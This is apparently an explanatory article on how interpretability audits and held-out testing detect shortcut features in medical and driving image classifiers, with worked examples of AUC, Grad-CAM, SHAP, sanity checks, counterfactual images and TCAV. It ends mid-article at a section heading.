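# Detecting spurious features in medical and driving perception models before deployment

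## What is a shortcut feature, and what would count as catching one?

A perception model is a computer program that turns an image, or a stream of images, into a judgement about what it shows, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, a mole looks malignant, or a pedestrian is standing in front of the car. Most such models are neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of writing the rules by hand. They gather a large set of images, called the training data, label each with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. They keep other labelled images back as test data and use the model's score on them to predict how well it will do in use.

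A shortcut feature, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is about, so a model that relies on it can fail elsewhere. Models learn these features because training favours any pattern that predicts the label. The medical examples in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) include surgical skin markings beside moles, chest drains, and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. A driving network can similarly rely on the car's own speed, since a stationary car usually stays still for the next moment. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trace the problem to confounders, which are third factors, such as a hospital's mix of patients, that influence both the disease label and a visible property of the image. The property then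 predicts the disease although neither causes the other.

Developers want to find such features before a model reaches patients or public roads. They can test the model on more and different data, or they can run an interpretability audit, which examines what the model relies on. Researchers disagree about how often an audit finds anything that testing would have missed.

### Shortcuts, errors and real risk factors

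Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy problem to distinguish shortcuts from other bad rules. A small network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule such as "any white pixel means a star" fails even on the training pictures, because both kinds of picture contain white pixels. An overfitted rule relies on accidents of the training pictures, so it does well on those but badly on fresh pictures from the same source. The network learned a shortcut, which was to classify the shapes by position. This worked on the training pictures and on fresh ones from the same source, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed where the shapes appeared.

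A shortcut differs from both noise and a plain error. Noise is variation with no stable relation to the label, and a model that has fitted it does badly on the ordinary test. A plain error is one wrong answer, perhaps because the image is blurred or the disease is rare. A shortcut underlies many answers, most of which may be right.

Deciding which features are shortcuts requires knowledge of the task. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and that removing such information from a model may make its diagnoses worse. Age also affects the risk of many conditions. A model that detects signs of age in a chest X-ray may be using a real risk factor, or it may be missing fluid around a young patient's lung because few young patients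 in the training data had any. The correlation looks the same in both cases. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, leave the final decision about what is spurious to domain experts.

A shortcut does not always fail at the next hospital, either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that appears on treated patients' X-rays wherever it is used. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a model could learn to detect the tube and then miss emergency patients who have not had one yet. They added that models exploiting such common medical practices may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. "Elsewhere" in the definition must therefore include other patients at the same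 hospital.

### A worked example with two hospitals

The usual score for a medical classifier is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Perfect ordering gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The formula in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) counts a tied pair as half.

In an invented example, Hospital A supplies 10,000 X-rays, of which 900 show pneumonia, and Hospital B supplies another 10,000, of which 100 do. The developers pool the images and split them at random, so the test set has the same proportions as the whole pool. For simplicity, the calculations below use the whole pool. Suppose the model has learned to recognise only the hospital, say from the typeface of a text marker in the corner, and gives every image from A the same high score and every image from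 B the same low score.

The pool holds 1,000 X-rays with pneumonia and 19,000 without, which makes 19,000,000 possible pairs of one positive and one negative. These pairs fall into four groups.

| X-ray with pneumonia from | X-ray without pneumonia from | Number of pairs | Each pair counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 900 × 9,900 = 8,910,000 | 1 (right order) |
| A | A | 900 × 9,100 = 8,190,000 | 0.5 (tie) |
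| B | B | 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 | 0.5 (tie) |
| B | A | 100 × 9,100 = 910,000 | 0 (wrong order) |

The correctly ordered pairs contribute 8,910,000, and the ties contribute half of 9,180,000, or 4,590,000. The total is 13,500,000, which divided by 19,000,000 gives 0.71.

A quicker calculation gives the same number. A supplies 900 of the 1,000 X-rays with pneumonia, a share of 0.900, and 9,100 of the 19,000 without, a share of 0.479. If a model gives only two scores, with the higher one going to X-rays from A, its AUC is one half plus half the difference between these shares, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.900 − 0.479) = 0.71.

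The marker at a third hospital is unfamiliar. If the model gives all of that hospital's images the same score, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The AUC is also 0.5 within hospital A and within hospital B, so the developers could have noticed the problem without a third hospital by calculating the AUC separately for each site. An October 2026 review, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, recommends breaking results down by site in this way, and also by disease prevalence.

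Real networks mix shortcuts with some medical signal, so their scores seldom fall so cleanly. When Zech and colleagues built a cohort with these same proportions from two real hospital systems, their model scored 0.860 on the pooled test and 0.650 at a third system. But 0.71 is not an absurdly low score for a model that uses no medical signal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid beer, and reached an AUC of 0.73, with 0.63 for avoiding refried beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, the networks used cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers, and when the researchers blocked one cue, the networks learned another.

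### Tests and audits

Held-out testing means measuring a model's performance on data kept out of training. An internal test uses data from the same source as the training data, like the pooled test set in the example. An external test uses data from a source that played no part in training, such as another hospital or city. Medical papers often call either one "validation", a word that *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) discourages as ambiguous. The difference between internal and external tests matters because internal test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on those correlations still scores well (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

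An intervention test changes one feature of the input, or one part of the model, and measures how the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues give a simple version, the spurious score. It uses images that lack the suspect feature and that the model does not assign to the class in question. The score is the share of these images that the model moves into that class when the feature is added, for instance by pasting in a hospital's tag. In their experiments, a model with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the feature, and one with a score below 0.1 counted as free of it. Newer tools can make subtler changes. *RoentMod*, from 2026, edits a real chest X-ray to add a chosen disease while keeping the patient's anatomy otherwise the same.

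An interpretability audit examines what a trained model relies on by looking at its internals or at explanations of its outputs. The explanation may be a map of the image regions that contributed most, an altered image that flips the prediction, or a picture of what a unit inside the network responds to. A careful audit also includes intervention tests. Held-out testing measures how often the model is right, while an audit identifies a feature the model relies on. In the two-hospital example, an external test would give a score of 0.5, and a successful audit would identify the text marker.

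### Conditions for a catch

Papers on interpretability contain many pictures of a network attending to the wrong thing, and they do not all show that an audit would have protected anyone. A stricter standard is useful. An audit has caught a shortcut when:

- nobody had told the auditor which feature to look for;
- an intervention confirmed that the model uses the feature;
- no test or incident had already shown the failure;
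- the finding came before deployment.

The auditor must start without being told what to look for, because anyone who has to approve a real model is in that position. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis, ready for use in a hospital, and doesn't know that it depends on a hospital tag in the X-rays. If a researcher tells her to check the tag, her job is much easier, and her success is little evidence that she would have thought of the tag herself.

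How much an auditor is told about what to look for can vary, though. In a chest X-ray experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), language-model agents rated features taken from inside an image network. One agent had to say whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. Another had to say only whether it marked a cue that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. The broader instruction is much closer to a real audit, but an agent given it still knows that there may be something to find, as does a radiologist who has read about drains and side markers.

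Confirming a suspected shortcut by intervention matters because audits raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods, which mark influential image regions, can point to a spurious signal even when the model does not depend on it. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran automatic shortcut detectors on artificial data with no shortcut, and three of the detectors reported one every time.

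Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Brown and colleagues retrained chest X-ray models many times, varying how much age information the models encoded. They then compared models that encoded about the same amount, enough to estimate a patient's age to within about nine years on average. When patients with and without fluid around the lung had similar ages in the training data, the models' performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age. When the researchers had exaggerated the age gap between those patients, performance differed by about 47% per decade. Measuring the encoded age information would not have distinguished these two groups of models. The team also studied a skin model trained on data in which patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly and performed unequally across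 ages, but varying the age information had no significant effect on that inequality.

To count as a catch, an audit must find the shortcut before a bad test score or an accident reveals the failure, because only then does the finding show that the audit added protection. Once an external test has come back at 0.5, the developers know that the model is broken and will not ship it, whatever the audit finds. An audit that then identifies the text marker explains a failure that the test had already caught.

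Catching a shortcut before deployment matters partly because, after release, the model's mistakes harm patients and road users. The search is also harder before release, because auditors don't yet have the complaints and odd cases that would show them where to look.

A finding that meets only some of these conditions can still be quite useful. Developers who have diagnosed a known failure know what to fix, so they can crop out the marker or rebalance the two hospitals' data and test again. Checking a feature that a radiologist already suspects can settle whether the suspicion is right. Finding a shortcut in a product on sale can justify a warning or a withdrawal. But none of this shows that an audit would find the next unknown shortcut in time. A safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) would need to show this if it relied on the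 audit alone.

### Planted shortcuts, research models and products

The value of a finding also depends on the model being tested. In some studies, researchers plant the shortcut themselves. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children in one age group, and in other runs added stripes or blurred the background. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) used properties the images already had, assembling breast MRI datasets in which the scanner's magnetic field strength or the image's orientation correlated with the label. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count misses and false alarms as well as successes, which no other kind of evidence allows so directly. However, planted shortcuts are less realistic. A model that changes its answer in more than 85% of cases when a tag appears is an extreme case, and a natural shortcut may be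 fainter, spread over the whole image, or mixed with real signs of disease.

Scientists train research models on real data for study, and any shortcuts arise naturally. Hill's knee X-ray networks are an example. Nobody has a full list of these shortcuts, so we can see what an audit finds but mostly not what it misses. Many of these studies also use public datasets whose faults are already well known, which makes it hard to say that the auditor didn't know about the shortcut beforehand.

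Products in use are the systems that hospitals buy and that cars use on public roads. Evidence about them bears most directly on safety, but it is the hardest to get because outside researchers can often run a commercial model but not inspect its internals. A company may also find a shortcut before release, fix it and publish nothing. A thin public record of catches in products is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, but it also gives regulators and hospitals nothing to rely on.

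## How do attribution maps and counterfactual images show what a model used?

Many audits begin by explaining a model's prediction for a single image. The auditor can use an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which highlights the regions that contributed most to the prediction, or a counterfactual image, which is a realistic altered version of the original that changes the prediction. In the two-hospital example, a good map would highlight the corner that holds the text marker. A good counterfactual would show the same X-ray with a different typeface in that corner, and the model would give it a different score.

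### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) described a still widely used attribution method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly its pattern appeared at each place in the image. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that produces these maps, where the patterns are complex enough to match parts of objects.

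The method also needs gradients. The gradient of the score with respect to one number in the grid is the rate at which the score would rise if that number rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, uses the average as the map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the score for the class in question, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions in the grid, and L is the attribution map.

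A hypothetical pneumonia classifier has two feature maps, each with four positions. The gradients are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 over map 1, which average 0.5, and −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2 over map 2, which average −0.2.

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
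| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The map is strongest in the top left, which should worry an auditor if the hospital prints its marker there. The bottom right lowers the pneumonia score, but the last step sets that region's value to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without this step. The step can also hide a shortcut. If hospital B's marker lowers the pneumonia score, a Grad-CAM map for pneumonia leaves the marker blank, and the auditor has to compute a second map for the negated score to see it.

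The grid is also coarse, with 14 by 14 positions in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used X-rays 320 pixels wide and a 10 by 10 grid, so each position covered 32 by 32 pixels. When a small letter sits beside a shoulder, the highlighted area can easily cover both.

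Chapagai and colleagues also point out that some networks finish by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. In these networks, the values in the attribution map, before negative ones are removed, add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows where in the image the evidence behind the score is, and it can't serve as an independent check on whether the score is right.

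### SHAP and LIME

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a method from cooperative game theory to divide a model's score among regions of the image. A region's share is the average change in the score when that region is revealed, over every possible order of revealing the regions. Suppose a classifier scores an X-ray 0.9 with everything visible, 0.7 with only the text marker visible, 0.2 with only the lungs visible and 0.1 with neither. The marker adds 0.6 if it is revealed first and 0.7 if it is revealed after the lungs, so its share is 0.65. The lungs get 0.15, and the two shares add up to the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. With many regions there are too many orders to try, so software estimates the shares from a sample of them.

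The auditor must also choose what replaces a hidden region. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 random X-rays from the training hospital as the background. If every background image has an identical marker in the same place, hiding the marker only replaces it with a copy, so its share of the attribution is zero however much the classifier relies on it.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a linear formula to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of one image. To make each copy, the software divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and blanks out a random set of them. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image. The software then finds the weights, one for each patch, that best predict the classifier's score from the patches left visible. A linear formula cannot represent a classifier that responds only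 when two patches appear together. Images with blanked-out patches may also look unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response to them may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

These methods can give different results for the same predictions. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For a convolutional network, the Grad-CAM and SHAP measurements correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME correlated with either at only 0.06 to 0.45. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, LIME and SHAP correlated moderately (0.51 to 0.62), and Grad-CAM correlated only weakly with either (0.08 to 0.22). An auditor who tries all three methods and keeps only the most striking map may well draw the wrong conclusion about what the model used.

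### The model-randomization check

An attribution map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several attribution methods with an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Some of the maps closely resembled the edge detector's output.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests an attribution map by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and computing the map again. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining it. The paper randomizes the layers one after another, starting at the output, and measures how similar the new map is to the original at each stage. It also trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the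 correct labels.

When researchers scrambled the network's layers, plain gradient maps, which use the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, changed substantially, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, produces crisp, attractive pictures, but it failed the test because its maps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, also failed. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were scrambled, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, no longer matched those in the original map.

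In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that failing a sanity check does not necessarily show that a method is unsound, because the result also depends on the task. A picture of one handwritten digit on a plain background has only one thing to highlight, so maps from a trained and an untrained network may match even if the method is sound. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed this time, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained ones.

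Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults. First, the check favours noisy methods. Even pure noise does very well, because two unrelated random maps are never similar. Second, the check can penalise faithful maps, because scrambling from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact for much of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the patch blank both before and after the scrambling. They also covered up parts of images to see which methods had identified the regions that mattered to the prediction. Guided Backpropagation beat several gradient methods that had done better on the randomization check. They concluded that the check is unfit for ranking methods.

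Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repaired versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and scrambles the network from the input end. This slightly narrowed the largest gap between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second scrambles the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more disordered, which avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel.

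Full scrambling still reveals some methods whose maps depend too little on the model. In *Playing the Network Backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) scrambled nearly all the weights of three standard networks. On one of them, VGG-16, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps then had almost no correlation with the originals. But on two of the three, the edges in maps from LIME and a common version of SHAP correlated with the original edges at about 0.86, because the software draws the patches from the image before it runs the model. A LIME map can therefore show a neat outline of a lung even when the network has learned nothing.

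An attribution map should change when the model's trained weights are scrambled, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this check necessary but not sufficient. The maps in a brain-tumour study, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), passed it. When the researchers scrambled the deeper layers, the new maps had correlations of 0.19 or lower with the originals, so the maps depended on the trained weights. But they located tumours poorly on 165 scans that experts had outlined, where the tumour filled 1.6% of the image on average. For transformer-based models, the maps often highlighted the image border. This could mean that the maps are inaccurate or that the models use something at the border. The check cannot distinguish these explanations, but an intervention test that replaced the border could.

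Good localisation does not guarantee a good result on the check either. On a vision transformer, one version of Zimmermann and colleagues' method located objects better than every competing method, but its maps also kept the highest rank correlation under scrambling, at about 0.45.

A clear failure is more informative, especially when the scrambling also changes the model's answers. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* scrambled only the last block of its networks, and the predicted class changed in between a third and two thirds of the images. Maps from one method, LeGrad, still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals, so an auditor can learn very little from such a map about the decision it accompanies.

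Most of this work concerns classifiers that give one answer per image. A car also needs object detectors, which locate each pedestrian or vehicle. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both of the 2018 checks to these detectors.

### Generating a counterfactual image

Even a faithful attribution map shows where the evidence was, but not what it was. If the map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the classifier may depend on the letter there, its typeface or the brightness of the film around it. Features with no particular location are even harder to identify from a map. A shift in colour balance changes every pixel of a photograph, and blur or fine skin texture can cover the whole image, so there is no region for the map to single out.

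In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five dermatology classifiers using counterfactual images instead of saliency maps. A mole's pigment pattern, number of colours and redness all occupy the same pixels, and they judged that saliency maps would probably have missed most of the features they found. Their five-step procedure adapts an earlier technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration.

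1. The auditors keep the classifier fixed throughout, so that they study the model as it is.
2. They set up a generator, a network that receives a photograph and a target score and returns an altered photograph. The scores run from 0 to 1 in ten bands, so the target might be the band from 0.9 to 1.
3. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. The generator incurs a penalty when the discriminator succeeds, which pushes it towards realistic pictures.
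4. The generator incurs another penalty when the classifier's score for the altered photograph misses the target.
5. The auditors pass the altered photograph back through the generator, with the original's band as the target, and penalise any difference between the result and the original. This keeps the alterations small.

The trained generator makes two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier rates benign and one that it rates malignant. Experts compare the two versions with each other rather than with the original, because a generator may leave the same slight traces on every image it produces. The auditors had to train a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections, and each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

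Auditors choose how far the counterfactual images may depart from the original. The earlier technique gave the last penalty a weight of 100, and DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 so that people could see the differences.

The newer technique also changes the discriminator. The earlier one compared each altered picture with real pictures that had received a similar score. Suppose photographs with high scores often include a ruler, but the classifier does not use the ruler. The generator would still learn to add rulers, because they make its pictures resemble the comparison set, and an auditor would report a shortcut that did not exist. The new discriminator compares altered pictures with real pictures of every score, which removes this pressure to add rulers.

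A generator can still change several things at once. Some of the malignant versions had darker skin around the mole, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether this represented skin tone or lighting. Separating such changes requires altering one feature at a time. They did this for colour, which a simple program can shift, and the classifiers' scores moved in the direction the counterfactuals had suggested. For most other features, such as the pigment pattern, they could not reliably alter one without affecting the others.

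Counterfactual images can also miss a shortcut. A generator learns which features to produce from its training images, so it may never produce one that is rare in them. DeGrave and colleagues give skin patches as an example. The generator may also make a change that experts cannot see or describe.

### From single explanations to an audit

An attribution map, or an image paired with its counterfactual, describes only one prediction. To learn what a model generally relies on, auditors have to examine many images, chosen by a rule set in advance so that striking cases are not overrepresented.

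Clustering is one way to examine thousands of maps. In spectral relevance analysis, software computes an attribution map for every image and groups similar maps, and a person then looks at a few from each group. If a classifier recognises pneumonia by a marker in the corner, the maps that highlight the corner should form their own group, even if nobody suspected the marker beforehand. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, note that researchers have used clustering to reveal "Clever Hans" models, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. However, clustering can't reveal what the maps fail to show, and a colour cast or a marker that moves around the image may not produce a clear group. A group can also reflect something harmless, such as patients who lay down for their X-rays.

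OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, replaces visual inspection with statistics. It divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by attribution and takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. It does this for the audited model and two comparison models. One learns the same task from data balanced for a suspect attribute, such as the patient's sex, and the other learns to predict that attribute. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the attribute model's than the balanced model's ranking is, the audited model may be using the attribute. This can work for cues that people cannot see, such as the signs of sex in a brain scan. But the auditor must name the attribute in advance and have it recorded for the training images, so a positive result would support an existing suspicion rather than uncover a new spurious feature.

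DeGrave and colleagues had two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, compare the benign and malignant versions without knowing which was which or which classifier had been involved. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the picture more likely to show a melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs each. The team then grouped these answers into a standard list but still let the dermatologists type new ones, so they could report features that nobody had anticipated.

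The work is slow but feasible. The study used 192 photographs and five classifiers, which makes 960 pairs, and each dermatologist needed about half an hour for a set of 20, or roughly 24 hours in total. A photograph counted only if its altered versions had no obvious flaws and changed the prediction for all five classifiers, so the results describe the kinds of image that the generators handled well.

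For each classifier, the team calculated the share of pairs in which the experts noted a given difference, and recorded whether it appeared more often in the benign or the malignant version. A frequently noted difference does not necessarily have a strong effect on the score, because the share also depends on how many photographs the feature is relevant to and how easily a dermatologist can see it. A faint change that greatly affects the score could therefore rank low.

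## How do feature visualization and concept attribution describe what a model has learned?

Attribution maps and counterfactual images both start from a particular picture. An auditor can also start from one part of the network and work out what it responds to in general. That part may be a unit (a single neuron or one of the pattern detectors in a convolutional layer) or a combination of many units. Without examining any individual prediction, the auditor in the two-hospital example might find a unit that responds to hospital A's typeface.

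### Drawing what excites a unit

Feature visualization usually works by gradient ascent on the input. The software starts from random noise, calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. The software repeats the step many times without changing the network's weights. The activation may have several peaks, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture.

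The procedure needs some restraint to give a legible result. The simplest possible unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, w · x. Its activation has no maximum, so the pixel values would grow for as long as the software ran. If the software instead maximises w · x − λ‖x‖², which penalises large pixel values, it settles on x = w/(2λ), a picture of the unit's own weights. Real units are more complicated, and for them the penalty alone can leave a fine speckle that excites the network but means nothing to a person. *SALVE* (2025) adds a second penalty, so that the software in effect maximises

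f(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where the total variation TV(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It also transforms the image at random before each step, so a pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly in place does not survive.

These additions affect what the auditor sees. For example, two scanners may differ mainly in the fine grain of their images, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. A penalty on fine detail would tend to remove that grain from the visualization.

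The alternative to synthesizing images is to run the network on a large set of real ones and collect those that activate a unit most. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites earlier research in which synthetic images explained little more than real ones did. However, real images contain many things at once. If a unit's top ten X-rays all show a chest drain, they probably all show very sick patients too, and may all come from the same portable scanner. Looking also at images that activate the unit moderately helps to identify which of these features it responds to.

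### Can the pictures mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered a network so that its visualizations were unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They chose a unit that responds to feathers in Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, and added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that visualization software produces. The circuit passes on the feather unit's signal when the input is a photograph and the signal of a unit that responds to donuts when the input is synthetic. Visualizing the circuit's output therefore produces a picture of a donut, although that output responds to feathers in real photographs.

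The detector was right 99.49% of the time. When the researchers altered the whole last layer in this way, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique needed no detector. It made all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

Both tricks require someone to edit the network, so they matter most when a developer submits its own model to an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues raise this possibility but do not know whether it is realistic. They also tested the more usual case of an unaltered network, using Inception-V1. If a synthetic picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same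 class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

They also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Even if the software finds the exact images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, knowing those images and activations does not guarantee, for neural networks in general, a better prediction of the unit's response to a new image than always guessing the value halfway between the two extremes. This information does not even guarantee that someone can tell which extreme the response will be closer to. Better predictions are guaranteed for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

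This is a worst-case result, and an auditor seldom needs to predict a unit's response to every possible image. A visualization that contains something like a hospital marker is useful if it leads the auditor to test the model with real markers. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend visualization for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside real images. They note that a developer can also manipulate the choice of real images.

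They saw two options: to make stronger assumptions about the network or to stop maximising activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes the second. The method collects real images that strongly activate the unit, or real images of the class, and records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to them. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages patterns repeated across the whole picture, which would produce far more high activations than a real image does. The method can also weight each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, so that grass does not appear merely because the animals in the reference photographs were standing on it.

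The new pictures are much easier to recognise. A ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the pictures made for it to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO, the strongest earlier method that also works on inner units. A separate model, CLIP, classified 66.6% of the new pictures correctly, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people also described the new pictures more accurately.

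The method from Görgün and colleagues answers the complaint that the pictures are illegible, but only part of the complaint that they are unfaithful. They show that their pictures of five dog breeds fall among the real photographs in the network's second-to-last layer, but their main experiments do not include the layer-by-layer check from 2023. The method would also have an advantage on that check, because it is designed to make the activations resemble those of real images. Still, one of their examples would be useful to an auditor. The units most relevant to "pineapple" appeared to detect groups of fruit, probably because many training photographs showed pineapples in groups. An auditor could use pictures of single pineapples to test whether the classifier depends on this.

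### Measuring the effect of a named concept

Concept attribution starts from a concept that a person can name. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). If dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them, an auditor might want to know whether rulers raise a classifier's melanoma score.

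1. The auditor collects photographs that contain a ruler and a second set of random photographs. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
2. The auditor runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer, which form a list of numbers for each photograph.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of lists. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the ruler side, is the concept activation vector v, scaled to length 1.
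4. For each melanoma photograph x, the auditor calculates how fast the melanoma score h would rise if the layer's activations f(x) moved slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

5. The TCAV score is the share of melanoma photographs for which S(x) is positive.

A real layer has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and there are five melanoma photographs.

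| Photograph | Gradient of the melanoma score | S(x) | Does the score rise along v? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | No |
| 4 | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | Yes |
| 5 | (0.0, 0.5) | 0.0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | Yes |

The TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. It depends only on the signs, so photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1, although its effect is a tenth as large. A very small positive effect in every photograph would give a score of 1. To learn how much rulers matter, the auditor would need an intervention test.

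Any two sets of photographs produce some direction, even if the "concept" set is random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5, the score expected if the direction has no consistent effect. In one network, they used this check to discard misleadingly high scores for "dotted" in the zebra class, while "striped" passed.

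Their medical demonstration used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs doctors use scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high. The model often misgraded grade 1 cases as grade 2, and the doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight.

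This was an early indication that concept attribution could help explain a medical model's errors, but TCAV did not uncover a spurious feature. The aneurysms are a real sign of the disease, the team chose the concepts in advance, and the misgrading was visible without TCAV.

### Does the direction match its name?

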